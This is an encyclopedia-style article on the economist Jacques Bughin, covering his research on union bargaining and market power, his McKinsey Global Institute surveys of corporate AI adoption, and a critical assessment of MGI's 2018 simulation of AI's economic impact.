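# Jacques Bughin: career and research on AI and the economy, from McKinsey to university and advisory work

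## Education, first posts and research on unions and competing firms

Jacques Bughin is a Belgian-trained economist who worked for the consultancy McKinsey & Company for 28 years and became a director of the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), its business and economics research arm. Since 2020 he has taught at the Solvay Brussels School of Economics and Management, part of the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), while advising companies and public bodies and investing in start-ups. Executives and policymakers know him mostly for studies of how digital technology and AI affect firms, jobs and growth. Labour economists are more likely to know his earlier work on how trade unions and firms divide profits, which he began as a doctoral student.

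### Training, 1982 to 1993

Bughin took his bachelor's and master's degrees in theoretical economics at the University of Namur between 1982 and 1987. His master's thesis, written in French, used business survey data to study rationing, which occurs when prices do not adjust enough to balance supply and demand, so some firms cannot buy or sell as much as they would like. He then spent a year in auditing and a year in data consulting at Andersen, and returned to Namur in 1989 for a year as a teaching assistant in statistics. From 1990 to 1992 he wrote a doctoral thesis at the Catholic University of Louvain on union-firm bargaining and imperfect competition in Belgian manufacturing. In 1992 he joined McKinsey and began teaching macroeconomics and industrial organisation (the study of how firms compete) at ULB, a post he held until 1993.

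These dates come from profiles supplied by Bughin or organisations he works with, and the profiles differ in places. The one on the website of the journal Management & Data Science lists both Namur and the University of Pennsylvania for his first degrees. A longer version of the same CV lists only Namur, and mentions Pennsylvania only as the affiliation of Marc Nerlove, who supervised his master's thesis with R. Deschamps. It is more likely that Bughin studied at Namur with a supervisor from Pennsylvania, because the longer version is more specific and suggests how Pennsylvania could have been added to the shorter one by mistake. The longer version also gives his rank at ULB as "lecturer", while the shorter one gives it as "Invited Professor".

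Sources also differ on the field of his doctorate. The Portulans Institute, which he advises, gives it as "economics, operations research, and strategy" in its profile *Jacques Bughin*, while the longer CV gives only economics. His research at the time fits the CV's description. According to *Details about Jacques Bughin*, a page in the economics research database EconPapers, three of his four working papers from 1990 were about Belgian hospitals, while three of four from 1991 and five of six from 1992 were about unions.

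### What a profit margin hides

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must take the others' choices into account. Firms in such a market can usually keep their price above marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, and economists use that gap as a measure of market power. When a trade union and a firm bargain, they negotiate over the firm's surplus, which is the revenue left after paying every input what it could earn elsewhere. In "right-to-manage" bargaining, they negotiate the wage and the firm then decides how many people to employ, while in "efficient" bargaining they negotiate wages and employment together.

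Bughin's early papers start from the question of how well a firm's profit margin measures its market power when a union captures part of the surplus. The union does so through higher wages, which appear in the accounts as a cost.

A hypothetical firm has sales of 100, spends 40 on materials and capital, and employs 40 people who could each earn 1 elsewhere. Its surplus is therefore 100 − 40 − 40 = 20. The union takes 40 percent of that surplus, or 8, which raises the wage bill from 40 to 48 and leaves a visible margin of 12. A non-union firm with a surplus of only 12 would show the same margin, although it would have much less market power.

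The standard model of such a bargain is the generalised Nash solution, in which the two sides behave as if they were maximising the product of their gains, each weighted by its bargaining power. Slightly simplified from the version in Abraham, Konings and Vanormelingen (2007), in *The Effect of Globalization on Union Bargaining and Price-Cost Margins of Firms*, the expression to maximise is:

[L(w − a)]^φ × [R − wL]^(1 − φ)

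Here L is employment, w the wage, a the wage workers could get elsewhere, R revenue after non-labour costs, and φ the union's power on a scale from 0 to 1. The bargained wage is w = (1 − φ)a + φR/L. For the invented firm, that gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 60/40 = 1.2 per worker, or 48 in all. The firm hires until one more worker adds exactly a to its revenue, so the bargained wage does not affect employment, output or price. The union's share changes who gets the surplus but not its size, so market power in this model should be measured against the cost at the outside wage (80), not the cost in the accounts (88).

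A production function, which relates output to inputs, can separate the union's part from the firm's, which accounts alone cannot do. Suppose the invented firm has constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output. Its mark-up, the ratio of price to marginal cost, is 100/80 = 1.25. A firm that buys materials at a going price will use them until one percent more raises output by the mark-up times their share of sales, here 1.25 × 0.40 = 0.5 percent. One percent more labour also raises output by 0.5 percent, but labour's share of sales is 0.48, which gives a ratio of only 0.5/0.48 = 1.04. An economist can therefore measure the full mark-up from non-labour inputs and what the union has taken from the shortfall on labour. Wrongly assuming that workers earn only their outside wage would lead to an estimated margin of 12 percent instead of 20 percent.

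### The Belgian tests and what later economists made of them

Bughin first applied this kind of reasoning to data in a working paper from his doctoral years, *Testing Oligopolistic Behavior within an Efficient Wage Bargaining Model* (Bughin, 1991). He used firm-level data for four Belgian manufacturing sectors and accounted for how each firm expects its rivals to respond. He concluded that wages reduce firms' market power, that the firm always has the stronger bargaining position, and that the firms with the largest market shares have most of the market power.

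Bughin's first journal article, *Union-Firm Efficient Bargaining and Test of Oligopolistic Conduct* (1993), studied the Belgian chemical industry using a translog production function, which lets the effect of each input on output vary with the mix of inputs. He also developed a test of whether firms and unions bargain over employment as well as wages. His estimates were consistent with market power in the product market that was "significantly eroded by union wage rents".

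Bughin (1996), in *Trade Unions and Firms' Product Market Power*, returned to four manufacturing sectors with the generalised Nash model. Wages again significantly reduced firms' market power, and firms again kept most of their bargaining power. The invented firm also keeps most of its surplus, 60 percent, but the union's 40 percent share is probably too high for Belgium, since Abraham and colleagues later estimated shares of between 6 and 18 percent, depending on the sector. Bughin also reported that the data did not reject efficient bargaining, which is weaker than confirming it, because noisy data can also fail to reject a wrong model.

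Later studies support Bughin's conclusion about the direction of the effect. Dobbelaere (2004) studied more than 7,000 firms over 1988–1995 in *Estimation of price-cost margins and union bargaining power for Belgian manufacturing*, and found that ignoring labour market imperfections leads economists to underestimate the margin of price over cost. Abraham and colleagues studied 6,125 Belgian manufacturers over 1996–2004 and estimated an average mark-up of 1.28 when they ignored unions and 1.35 when they accounted for them. They cite Bughin's 1993 and 1996 articles as among the few earlier attempts to measure firms' pricing power and unions' bargaining power together.

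The size of the effect is much less settled. Expressed as a share of price, the two mark-ups of Abraham and colleagues are margins of about 22 and 26 percent, a difference of four points. Soares (2019), in *Price-cost Margin and Bargaining Power in the European Union*, estimated the Belgian manufacturing margin at 18 percent with a competitive labour market and 34 percent with bargaining, a difference of sixteen points. Soares used later years and a different estimation method, and the gap between the two results suggests that any single estimate of how much of the margin unions hide is unreliable.

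The model itself is also disputed, and this matters more than the numbers. The correction assumes efficient bargaining, in which the union and the firm bargain over wages and employment together. If the firm instead chooses employment on its own after the wage is settled, the bargained wage is its true marginal cost of labour, and the visible margin needs no adjustment. Soares points out that the method cannot distinguish this case from a competitive labour market, because the estimated union power is zero in both. Abraham and colleagues did find efficient bargaining in Belgium. But Dumont, Rayp and Willemé (2006), in *Does internationalization affect union bargaining power?*, tested several bargaining regimes on firms in five EU countries and found that the data clearly favoured labour hoarding, in which firms keep more workers than current output requires. If they are right, Bughin's formula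 misdescribes how firms choose employment, and his split between firm and union would need to be estimated again.

Belgium was a good place to look for a union effect because, as Abraham and colleagues describe it, the country had strong unions, rigid product markets and wages indexed to prices. Failure there would have cast doubt on the theory, so the Belgian results count in its favour, but they could not show how much unions take where unions are weaker. In Soares's comparison of eleven EU countries, ignoring workers' share lowered the average estimated margin from 24 to 14 percent, so the understatement is not confined to Belgium. Soares also found that workers had less bargaining power in Estonia, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia than in Belgium.

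Such estimates also do not establish cause and effect. Sectors with high margins tend to have strong unions, perhaps because workers organise where they see profits worth sharing, or because unions squeeze profits until some firms leave and the survivors face less competition. Soares notes that the evidence fits both explanations.

### Why a firm might want a union, or a rival with one

Bughin (1995), in the *Review of Industrial Organization*, argued that a profit-seeking firm can gain an advantage over competitors through efficient bargaining, which gives a union a say over employment. The paper modelled Cournot competition, in which rival firms each choose how much to produce. A firm that bargains over jobs can end up with more workers than it would choose at the agreed wage, and so produce more than it otherwise would. A credible commitment to higher output can lead rivals to produce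 less. The model implies that firms concede more power over employment where the union has less power over wages, and tests on a panel of Belgian firms did not reject that prediction.

Bughin took the idea further with Stefano Vannini, an economist at Louvain and his main coauthor in this period. In *To be (unionized) or not to be?*, Vannini and Bughin (2000) asked whether competing firms might choose to recognise unions. They showed that firms engaged in efficient bargaining might accept the higher costs to gain market power, provided the union is weak enough.

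Bughin's most cited article on EconPapers is *Strategic Direct-investment Under Unionized Oligopoly* (Bughin and Vannini, 1995), a study of foreign investment with 81 citations, against 32 for his next most cited. Bughin and Vannini had presented it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 1993. Earlier theory had treated a multinational's choice between exporting to a country and building a plant there as a move in a game against local firms. Bughin and Vannini added unemployment in the host country and unions strong enough to bargain over wages.

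The results depend on whether the union can organise the new plant. If it can, unions are indifferent between the multinational exporting and investing, and unionisation deters the investment because the multinational would have to share its surplus as local firms do. If the multinational can stay non-union, unions would rather it exported, but it has a reason to invest because it can compete against unionised local firms without their wage costs. Strong unions may therefore attract or deter foreign plants, depending on a detail of labour law or practice that a simple ranking of countries by union strength would not show.

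Bughin and Vannini's result is theoretical and depends on their assumptions about who bargains over what. They did not set out to measure how many plants unions had attracted or deterred. Other theorists have used the result as a starting point. The citation list on *Jacques Bughin*, a page in EconPapers' sister index IDEAS, includes papers on technology licensing, cross-border mergers and, as late as 2024, unionised dockworkers.

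Nearly all of these articles appeared while Bughin was a consultant. In *Union-Firm Bargaining Scope and Structure under Strategic Foreign Direct Investment* (1994), written with Vannini, he gave both ULB and McKinsey as his affiliations, although his ULB teaching post ended in 1993 according to his CVs. In 1999 he published sole-authored papers on what unions and oligopolists choose to bargain over and on how profit-sharing contracts affect a firm's exposure to market-wide risk. The last paper in the series, again with Vannini, was on unions and the welfare effects of foreign investment and appeared in the journal *LABOUR* in 2003. By then he had been a McKinsey partner for several years.

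## McKinsey career, coauthors and surveys of executives

McKinsey elected Bughin a partner in 1998, six years after he joined. He became a senior partner in 2005 and a director of the McKinsey Global Institute in 2016, and held both posts until he left in 2020. According to his CV at the European Internet Forum, he spent four of his years as a consultant abroad, in New York, Toronto and Amsterdam. Gao, in *McKinsey Global Institute Director Jacques Bughin* (2019), says he also worked in London and Montreal.

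The Portulans Institute describes him both as a director in McKinsey's Brussels office and as a director of MGI. Only the MGI post was a research job, as McKinsey also used "director" to mean senior partner.

### Client work

Bughin advised mainly media, telecoms and online companies, along with some in health care, financial technology, travel and logistics. According to Gao, in 2019 he was also a leader in McKinsey's practices for media and entertainment, corporate finance and strategy.

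Some of his articles apply financial theory to problems that media clients would have recognised. Management & Data Science lists "Black-Scholes Meets Seinfeld" (2000), named after a formula for pricing stock options and a television comedy, and a 2001 article on "real options" in broadcasting. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Suppose a series costs 22 to make and is equally likely to be worth 30 or 10. A broadcaster that orders it unseen expects to lose 2. If the broadcaster first pays 2 for a pilot that reveals the show's value, it can order the series only if it is worth 30. It then has a 50% chance of making 8, so its expected gain after paying for the pilot is 2.

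By 2015 Bughin was using newer kinds of data on the same industries. In an article that year, he estimated telecoms sales from Google searches and the mood of Twitter posts.

### A research institute inside a consultancy

Bughin directed MGI with two other senior partners, Lola Woetzel and James Manyika, who was its chairman. He probably had a smaller role there first. The author's note to his *Le prochain printemps de l'IA*, a French commentary on AI, describes him as a member of the MGI Council who advised on research into technology, innovation and European growth.

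MGI builds its estimates from firms and industries up to whole economies, an approach it calls "micro to macro". For its report on automation, *A future that works* (January 2017), for example, Manyika's team broke about 800 occupations down into some 2,000 activities, judged which of them existing technology could perform, and added up the hours that people spent on those activities. They concluded that technology could in principle take over about half of all paid working time, but fewer than 5 percent of occupations in full. With this approach, readers can see which jobs and industries contribute most to a total. But the total depends on the team's judgments, so an error in rating a common activity would carry through to the figure for the whole economy.

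McKinsey's partners fund this research, and MGI states that no business, government or other institution commissions it. This protects it from clients who might want to order or suppress a conclusion. But the partners earn their money by advising companies, often on the same technologies that MGI studies, and Bughin led client practices while he directed research. A finding that the best companies are pulling away from the rest also helps McKinsey sell its advice to companies that want to catch up. The finding may still be right, but results that outsiders can check deserve more weight.

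### From web tools to AI

Bughin had been surveying executives about technology for years before he became an MGI director. In *The rise of the networked enterprise* (2010), he and Michael Chui, then a senior fellow at MGI, asked more than 3,000 executives how their companies used web tools such as blogs, wikis and social networks. Companies that used the tools most widely, both among staff and with customers and suppliers, were more likely to report gains in market share. Bughin and Chui could not tell whether the tools had caused the gains, because well-run companies may have been quicker to try new tools.

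Manyika and Chui then led MGI's *Big data* (2011), and Bughin was a coauthor. It estimated the value that several sectors could create by analysing very large data sets, including about $300 billion a year in US health care. Bughin alone wrote a later article on the subject, "Big data, big bang" (2016), in the *Journal of Big Data*.

Author order gives a rough idea of who led the later reports. A list at Syracuse University names seven authors for *A future that works*, with Manyika first and Bughin fourth. Bughin is first on *Artificial Intelligence: The next digital frontier?* (June 2017) and *Skill shift* (May 2018), and Eric Hazan, a senior partner in McKinsey's Paris office, is second on both.

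In *Skill shift*, Bughin, Hazan and their coauthors examined how automation would change the skills that employers need. They projected that by 2030 people in the United States and Western Europe would spend 55 percent more working hours using technological skills than in 2016, and 24 percent more using social and emotional skills. Hours spent on work that requires only basic cognitive skills, such as simple data entry, would fall by 15 percent. These projections depend on assumptions about how quickly companies would automate, which is one reason surveys of companies' actual use of AI were important to Bughin's research.

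Manyika had an Oxford doctorate and degrees in AI and robotics, mathematics and computer science, according to the Berggruen Institute's *James Manyika*. He had also advised the US government, and President Obama appointed him vice-chair of the White House's Global Development Council. He joined Google in early 2022 as senior vice president of technology and society. Chui continued to do AI research at McKinsey and was still a coauthor of its annual AI survey in 2025.

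Jeongmin Seong worked with Bughin on the 2018 simulation of AI's effect on the world economy while a senior fellow at MGI in Shanghai. Seong is now a partner in Tokyo and leads research on global connections, according to the McKinsey Global Institute's *Our People* page. The same page lists Woetzel among MGI's alumni and shows that a chair and five directors now run the institute.

### The survey of 1,600 executives

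Two surveys from 2017 provided much of the evidence for Bughin's later work on AI, including the 2018 projection of AI's effect on growth. McKinsey published results from one of them that October. About 1,600 executives answered questions about their companies' strategy, growth and use of twelve digital technologies. For each technology, they reported whether their company was not using it, piloting it, using it at scale in one unit, or using it at scale throughout the organisation.

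McKinsey's *How digital reinventors are pulling away from the pack* divides companies into four groups based on the executives' descriptions. One group is "digital natives". The other three are established companies that compete digitally in their own industry, use digital technology to enter new industries, or still compete in traditional ways. McKinsey calls every group except the last "digital reinventors".

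Established companies that competed digitally in their own industry were twice as likely as traditional ones to use AI tools, such as virtual assistants and computer vision, across the organisation. They were twice as likely to report revenue growth of 25 percent or more a year over the previous three years, though only about one in ten did. They spent more than three times as large a share of revenue on digital projects. McKinsey also reported that digital reinventors earned at least twice the returns on digital investments that traditional companies did.

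A similar gap appeared in technologies other than AI. Among the established companies competing digitally, 44 percent used design thinking, a way of developing products around users' needs, at scale in at least part of the business. Among traditional companies, 44 percent had not begun a pilot.

McKinsey concluded that hesitant companies should invest more boldly. The survey only weakly supports that advice, because the same person at each company described its strategy, its use of technology and its growth. Executives at fast-growing companies may be more inclined to call them digital and to credit digital projects with the growth. Growing companies also have more money to spend on technology, so growth may lead to investment as well as result from it. A survey of existing companies also misses those that invested boldly and failed.

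The executives also estimated how much of their revenue would be at risk over the next three years if their companies did nothing more about digital competition. The average was 31 percent, but it was higher in two of Bughin's main client industries, telecoms (44 percent, from only 50 people) and media (39 percent, from 82).

McKinsey then compared these estimates across twelve industries. Revenue at risk rose with the market share of digital natives and with that of established companies competing digitally. Each share could statistically account for about half of the variation between industries (r² values of 0.49 and 0.51). McKinsey inferred that established companies were at least as great a threat as digital natives. But some industries, such as media, sell products that are easy to move online, which could explain both the number of digital competitors and the fear of losing revenue.

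Such estimates are also hard to check, and executives' forecasts about technology can be far from accurate. In one McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. In the following year's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), about half that share reported that this had happened, and 39 percent expected a reduction in the year ahead.

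### Who answers a survey

Surveys like the one of 1,600 executives typically have response rates of 10 to 15 percent. A low rate can bias the results if the people who answer differ from those who do not, and executives who care about digital technology are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

A small difference in executives' willingness to answer a survey can have a large effect on the results. For example, McKinsey might write to 10,000 executives, 2,000 of whom work at companies that use AI. If 20 percent of those 2,000 reply, but only 10 percent of the others, McKinsey receives 400 answers from AI users and 800 from the rest. The response rate is a normal 12 percent, but a third of the companies in the sample use AI, compared with a fifth of the companies McKinsey contacted.

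McKinsey usually weights the answers in its global surveys by each country's share of world GDP. This stops a country with many respondents from dominating the results, but it cannot remove a bias towards AI users that is found in every country. To detect that bias, researchers need to know something about the companies that did not answer, or to compare the results with a representative survey.

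### The survey of 3,000 firms

The other survey, which Bughin, Hazan and their colleagues used in *Artificial Intelligence: The next digital frontier?*, covered more than 3,000 firms in 14 sectors and ten countries. They asked senior executives whether their firms used any of five kinds of AI (robotics and autonomous vehicles, computer vision, language, virtual agents and machine learning) and how extensively. Only 20 percent reported using at least one at scale or in a core part of the business. Many of the others were unsure that AI would pay for itself.

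Firms with fewer than ten employees made up 27 percent of the sample, far below their share of all firms, which is above 90 percent in the European Union. This under-representation matters for estimates of how many firms use AI, since large firms were more likely to use it. It matters less for a study of total output or employment, because very small firms account for a much smaller share of both.

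A more serious problem is that the survey covered only executives who already knew about AI. This probably overstated AI use, since the firms of executives who had never considered it presumably used it least. The survey could also have understated use in some cases, because the head of a large firm might not know that one department was testing a virtual assistant and so might report no AI at all.

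Official figures suggest that the first problem was the larger one. Coles (2020) reported in *Census Data Finds Low AI Adoption Rate for Enterprise* that fewer than 10 percent of US companies were using AI in late 2018, and that most of those were larger firms. Part of the difference arises because the US Census Bureau counted the use of machine learning, a narrower definition than MGI's. But MGI's 20 percent was for an earlier year and left out firms that were only experimenting, so the true gap is probably wider than it appears.

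Bughin's main conclusion from the survey, that few firms had moved from trying AI to relying on it, holds up well. The sample was tilted towards early movers, which should overstate use at scale, yet the figure was still low. The same tilt makes 20 percent a poor estimate for firms in general.

The survey is less convincing on how AI affected the firms that used it. Bughin and his coauthors reported that early adopters with strong digital skills and an active AI strategy had higher profit margins than other firms. But more profitable firms can better afford to experiment, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether the profits or the AI came first.

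Later surveys show the same difficulty in moving beyond trials and a similar difference between samples. In 2025, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations used AI, but only 7 percent said they had fully scaled it, according to McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale*. Soon afterwards, researchers at the Atlanta Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in a survey designed to be representative. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI and that it had so far had small effects on employment and productivity, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

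Even that sample excludes British businesses with fewer than ten employees, according to Davis, one of the economists who worked on it. McKinsey's figure also comes from a different mix of countries, so the nineteen-point difference does not measure bias alone. But it is in the same direction as the difference between MGI's 2017 survey and the US census data.

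## The 2018 simulation of AI's effect on the world economy

In September 2018, Bughin, Seong, Manyika, Chui and Raoul Joshi published *Notes from the AI frontier*, a McKinsey Global Institute discussion paper. It used the two 2017 surveys of firms' AI use to estimate how much AI might add to world output by 2030. A version of the paper, *Assessing the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), opened a series on emerging trends from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms.

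### How the simulation works

Bughin and his coauthors began by estimating what makes a firm adopt AI. They used a logit model, which turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability between 0 and 1. In simplified form:

z = b₀ + b₁ × rivals' adoption + b₂ × digital capabilities + b₃ × other AI in use + b₄ × expected profit

probability of adopting = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights, b₀ to b₄, come from the survey answers. A positive weight means that firms with more of that factor were more likely to have adopted AI, other things being equal.

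The team then projected these estimates to 2030. When the weight on rivals' adoption is positive, each firm that adopts makes others more likely to adopt, so adoption speeds up. The team expected an S-curve, with slow growth at first while firms pay for the technology and learn to use it, and faster growth once competition builds.

In the simulation, adoption could mean one pilot of one type of AI, while full absorption meant using all five types across the whole organisation. The five were computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, machine learning and robotic process automation (software that carries out routine office steps). According to *How competition is driving AI's rapid adoption*, a Harvard Business Review article on the same simulation, about 33 percent of companies had adopted some AI at the start and about 70 percent might have done so by 2030. The share with full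 absorption would rise from 3 percent to about 35 percent.

The team considered seven channels through which firms' use of AI could affect world output. Three concern production: firms add workers and equipment to develop and run AI, they replace labour with machines, and they sell new or better products. Two more are gains to the wider economy, from closer links between countries and from reinvesting the wealth that AI creates. The last two reduce the gains. They are the expense of moving to AI and the harm it does to others, such as workers who lose their jobs.

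In the simulation, the five positive channels together add 26 percent to output by 2030, with labour substitution and new products contributing most. Subtracting the costs leaves a net gain of 16 percent, or about $13 trillion.

The costs therefore take a little over a third of the gross gain in 2030. Five years in, they would take 80 percent, according to *3 'AI divides' and what we can do about them*, a commentary by Bughin and van Zeebroeck from the same month. This larger early share is one reason the team expected AI's contribution to growth to be at least three times higher by 2030 than over the first five years.

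A gain of 16 percent from 2018 to 2030 is about 1.2 percent a year, compounded over twelve years, on top of the growth that would have happened without AI. The $13 trillion is the extra output in 2030 alone.

The accountancy firm PwC had recently published a rival estimate of up to 14 percent, or $15.7 trillion, as Wladawsky-Berger (2018) noted on his blog. PwC's percentage is smaller than MGI's but its dollar figure is larger, which suggests that the two used different baselines. MGI's figures imply a baseline of about $81 trillion (13/0.16), roughly world output at the time. PwC's imply about $112 trillion (15.7/0.14), probably a projection of output in 2030. Comparing only the percentages would therefore wrongly suggest that MGI was more optimistic.

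### Gaps between firms, workers and countries

The team expected the gains to be very uneven. Front-runners, the firms that fully absorb AI within five to seven years, could double their cash flow by 2030, or about 6 percent growth a year, although it might be negative in the early years. Firms that do not adopt AI could lose about 20 percent of their cash flow.

Front-runners gain partly by taking business from slower competitors. That business makes them richer without adding to world output, so the case for hurrying is stronger for a single firm than for an economy. For the same reason, adding up the gains of successful firms is not a way to estimate the effect on the economy.

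Some coverage misreported the result. Axios' *The devilishly quiet age of AI* (2018) reported that companies that do not embrace AI could lose 20 percent of their revenue, but the simulation's figure was for cash flow. For a company with revenue of 100 and cash flow of 10, this error turns a loss of 2 into a loss of 20.

The team projected that jobs made up of repetitive tasks or requiring few digital skills would shrink from about 40 percent of employment to about 30 percent, and that their share of total wages would fall from 33 to 20 percent. By these figures, average pay in such jobs would drop from about 83 percent of the average for all workers (33/40) to about 67 percent (20/30). The team expected little change in total employment.

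Leading countries could gain 20 to 25 percent, and developing countries only 5 to 15 percent. High wages, ageing populations and slow growth give firms in rich countries more reason to replace labour with machines. Poorer countries can often raise productivity more cheaply by copying best practice. The McKinsey Global Institute named China as a possible exception because of its national AI strategy and heavy investment.

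### How far to trust the numbers

Bughin and his coauthors presented their analysis as a guide to AI's potential impact, based on what was known at the time. The $13 trillion figure assumes the simulation's average level of adoption and absorption, so the actual gain could be larger or smaller. Some readers missed that qualification. Axios, for example, wrote that AI adoption "will add $13 trillion a year to global production", although it also quoted the paper's warning that passive countries were unlikely to benefit.

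A more serious problem is that the estimated effect of rivalry has opposite signs for different technologies. The weight on rivals' adoption is 5.01 for machine learning and −5.53 for robotics. These estimates are the basis for Harvard Business Review's claim that pressure from peers is the largest influence on the decision to adopt AI, about ten times stronger than expected profit.

These are large effects. If the model counts rivals' adoption as a share between 0 and 1, a firm with a 20 percent chance of adopting machine learning would have a 29 percent chance after the share of rivals using it rose by ten percentage points. For robotics, the same increase would cut the firm's chance from 20 percent to 13 percent.

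The negative sign may make economic sense. Robots are expensive, and a firm whose rivals have already used them to cut costs may not expect to sell enough to pay for its own. Bughin's 1995 paper on unions used a similar idea, in which one firm's commitment to higher output leads its rivals to produce less. If so, competition speeds up the spread of some kinds of AI and slows the spread of others.

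The positive sign for machine learning may not show influence either. Firms in the same industry have similar customers and data and the same software suppliers, so they could all adopt machine learning at about the same time without paying attention to each other. A regression on one year's answers would still show that firms with many adopting rivals tend to adopt. This matters more in a simulation than in a survey report because the team projected the relationship twelve years ahead. If rivals do not influence each other, the acceleration in the S-curve is too strong.

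The simulation also relies on the survey of 3,000 firms, which over-represented AI users, so its starting figure of 33 percent is probably too high. A team at ULB analysed the surveys separately, which could catch mistakes in the regressions but not correct the bias in the sample.

In a test of the effect of faster adoption, raising the average level of adoption and absorption from 48 to 53 percent adds 1.4 percentage points to output, or a little over $1 trillion. Ten percent more use of AI therefore increases the gain by about 9 percent, so a small error in the assumed level of adoption would change the result but not overturn it.

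The model excludes ethical problems, cybersecurity and consumer benefits that do not appear in GDP, such as the time a free service saves people, so the test does not cover them. Leaving out consumer benefits makes the estimate too low as a measure of what AI is worth to people, while leaving out security failures and misuse makes it too high. The simulation does not show which omission is larger.

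### How Bughin presented the findings

Over the next thirteen months, Bughin wrote three commentaries based on this research, each with a different coauthor and a different emphasis.

In September 2018, Bughin and his coauthor Nicolas van Zeebroeck, a professor at ULB's Solvay Brussels School, argued that the most discussed risks of AI might not be the gravest. They worried more about gaps between firms, workers and countries than about a net loss of jobs to machines. They expected short-term pain before long-term gains, and warned that if the pain came while people were already frustrated by unequal benefits, it could set off a backlash against the technology.

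Bughin and van Zeebroeck did not consider every gap harmful, because the economy becomes healthier when workers and capital move to better-performing companies. They recommended that developing countries strengthen their digital foundations and that firms do more to train lower-skilled people. These recommendations leave open what happens to people whom neither measure reaches. Based on the paper's own figures, there could be many of them.

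In July 2019, Bughin wrote about technology and wellbeing with Christopher Pissarides, who shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for research on how workers and jobs find each other. Their Project Syndicate commentary, *Don't squander the techno revolution*, drew on a method by the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow that combines consumption, leisure, inequality and length of life in a single measure. Pissarides and Bughin found that AI and other new technologies could raise welfare in the United States and Europe by more than computers had. But they also found a threat to incomes and employment in all the likely scenarios, including the good ones. They called for retraining on the scale of the GI Bill, the 1944 US law that paid for the education of returning soldiers.

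They also argued that firms using AI to innovate would probably do better than firms using it to cut labour costs. This fits poorly with the simulation, where replacing labour is one of the two largest sources of growth. If firms took the advice, some of the projected gain from replacing labour would disappear, and new products would have to make up for it.

Bughin and Manyika gave the most optimistic account in October 2019, in the Project Syndicate article *The coming of AI Spring*. They wrote that AI could add "as much as $13 trillion", a phrase that makes an average result sound like an upper limit. They also wrote that AI and related technologies could improve welfare by 0.5 to 1 percent a year until 2030, and they expected the largest benefits in health and longevity.

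It also lists more dangers than the other commentaries. Manyika and Bughin mentioned misuse of AI in surveillance, warfare and politics, biased algorithms, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, and "deep fakes" that could be used to manipulate elections or commit fraud. They still said that AI's benefits would outweigh its negative side effects and transition costs. The simulation cannot support that judgment for these dangers because it did not include ethics or cybersecurity.

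In the three commentaries, Bughin wrote most often about economic risks: unequal gains, workers without the right skills, and governments and firms that fail to manage the change. He did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI systems in any of them.

### Later estimates of growth

The simulation uses data from 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It predates generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. The survey included the categories "natural language" and "virtual assistants", but the executives who answered were thinking of much narrower tools.

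Economists have since produced very different estimates. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen of them. The lowest is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year.

In Acemoglu's calculation, AI could affect 20 percent of tasks in the US economy, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, within ten years. Automating a task saves 27 percent of its labour cost, which reduces total labour costs by about 1.2 percent. Because labour is only part of total costs, productivity rises by about 0.7 percent.

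This estimate is now dated. Acemoglu took the savings and the share of tasks that AI can profitably perform from studies of earlier systems, and both should rise as AI improves and gets cheaper. The calculation also leaves out new products, one of the two largest channels in MGI's simulation.

Most of the 2025 estimates in Cunningham's collection are higher than Acemoglu's but below MGI's 1.2 percent. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected 0.15 percentage points a year for the United States, and economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected 0.2 for Europe. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points for labour productivity in countries that use AI heavily, only the top of which reaches MGI's figure. In 2023, MGI estimated that generative AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 points. That range covers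 only generative AI, so it does not replace the 2018 result.

At the other extreme, growth reached 30 percent a year by 2035 in a model from the research group Epoch AI. The model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do nearly all work and that the world will invest enormous sums to make that happen. Ege Erdil, its lead author, said he did not expect such growth in the United States within ten years.

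In October 2026, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. That is less than half of MGI's rate.

Slower adoption is unlikely to explain the difference. Half a point a year for twelve years comes to about 6 percent, ten points less than MGI's 16. In MGI's sensitivity test, a five-point change in adoption and absorption changed output by 1.4 points. At that rate, adoption and absorption in 2030 would have to be about 12 percent instead of 48 to lower output by ten points. This is rough because the relationship may not hold so far from the values the team tested, but it suggests that MGI and the more cautious forecasters disagree mostly about how much a firm's output rises once it uses AI.

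Growth figures for 2026 cannot yet show whether MGI's estimate was right. Georgieva describes the current boom as a boost to demand from spending on data centres and hardware. The productivity gain that MGI tried to estimate is still mostly in the future, and MGI expected it to arrive late.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Whether firms appear on course for MGI's 70 percent depends on the survey. In the central banks' survey of four rich countries, 69 percent of firms already used AI. But in late April 2026, the US Census Bureau found that only 19.8 percent of American businesses had used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*).

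Much of that gap probably comes from firm size. Most businesses are very small, and the Census Bureau's rate for those with at least 250 employees was 35.3 percent in March. MGI's definition is also broad, since a single pilot is enough to meet it. The 70 percent figure looks reachable for larger firms in rich countries, but much less so for all firms worldwide.

Full absorption is a better test because the projected gains depend on firms using AI widely, not just trying it. Yu and colleagues measured something close to this by extracting the passages about AI from the annual reports that S&P 500 companies, which are large US companies, must file with the financial regulator. A language model then scored each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). Companies face legal penalties for misleading statements in these filings, so they have less freedom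 to exaggerate than in a survey.

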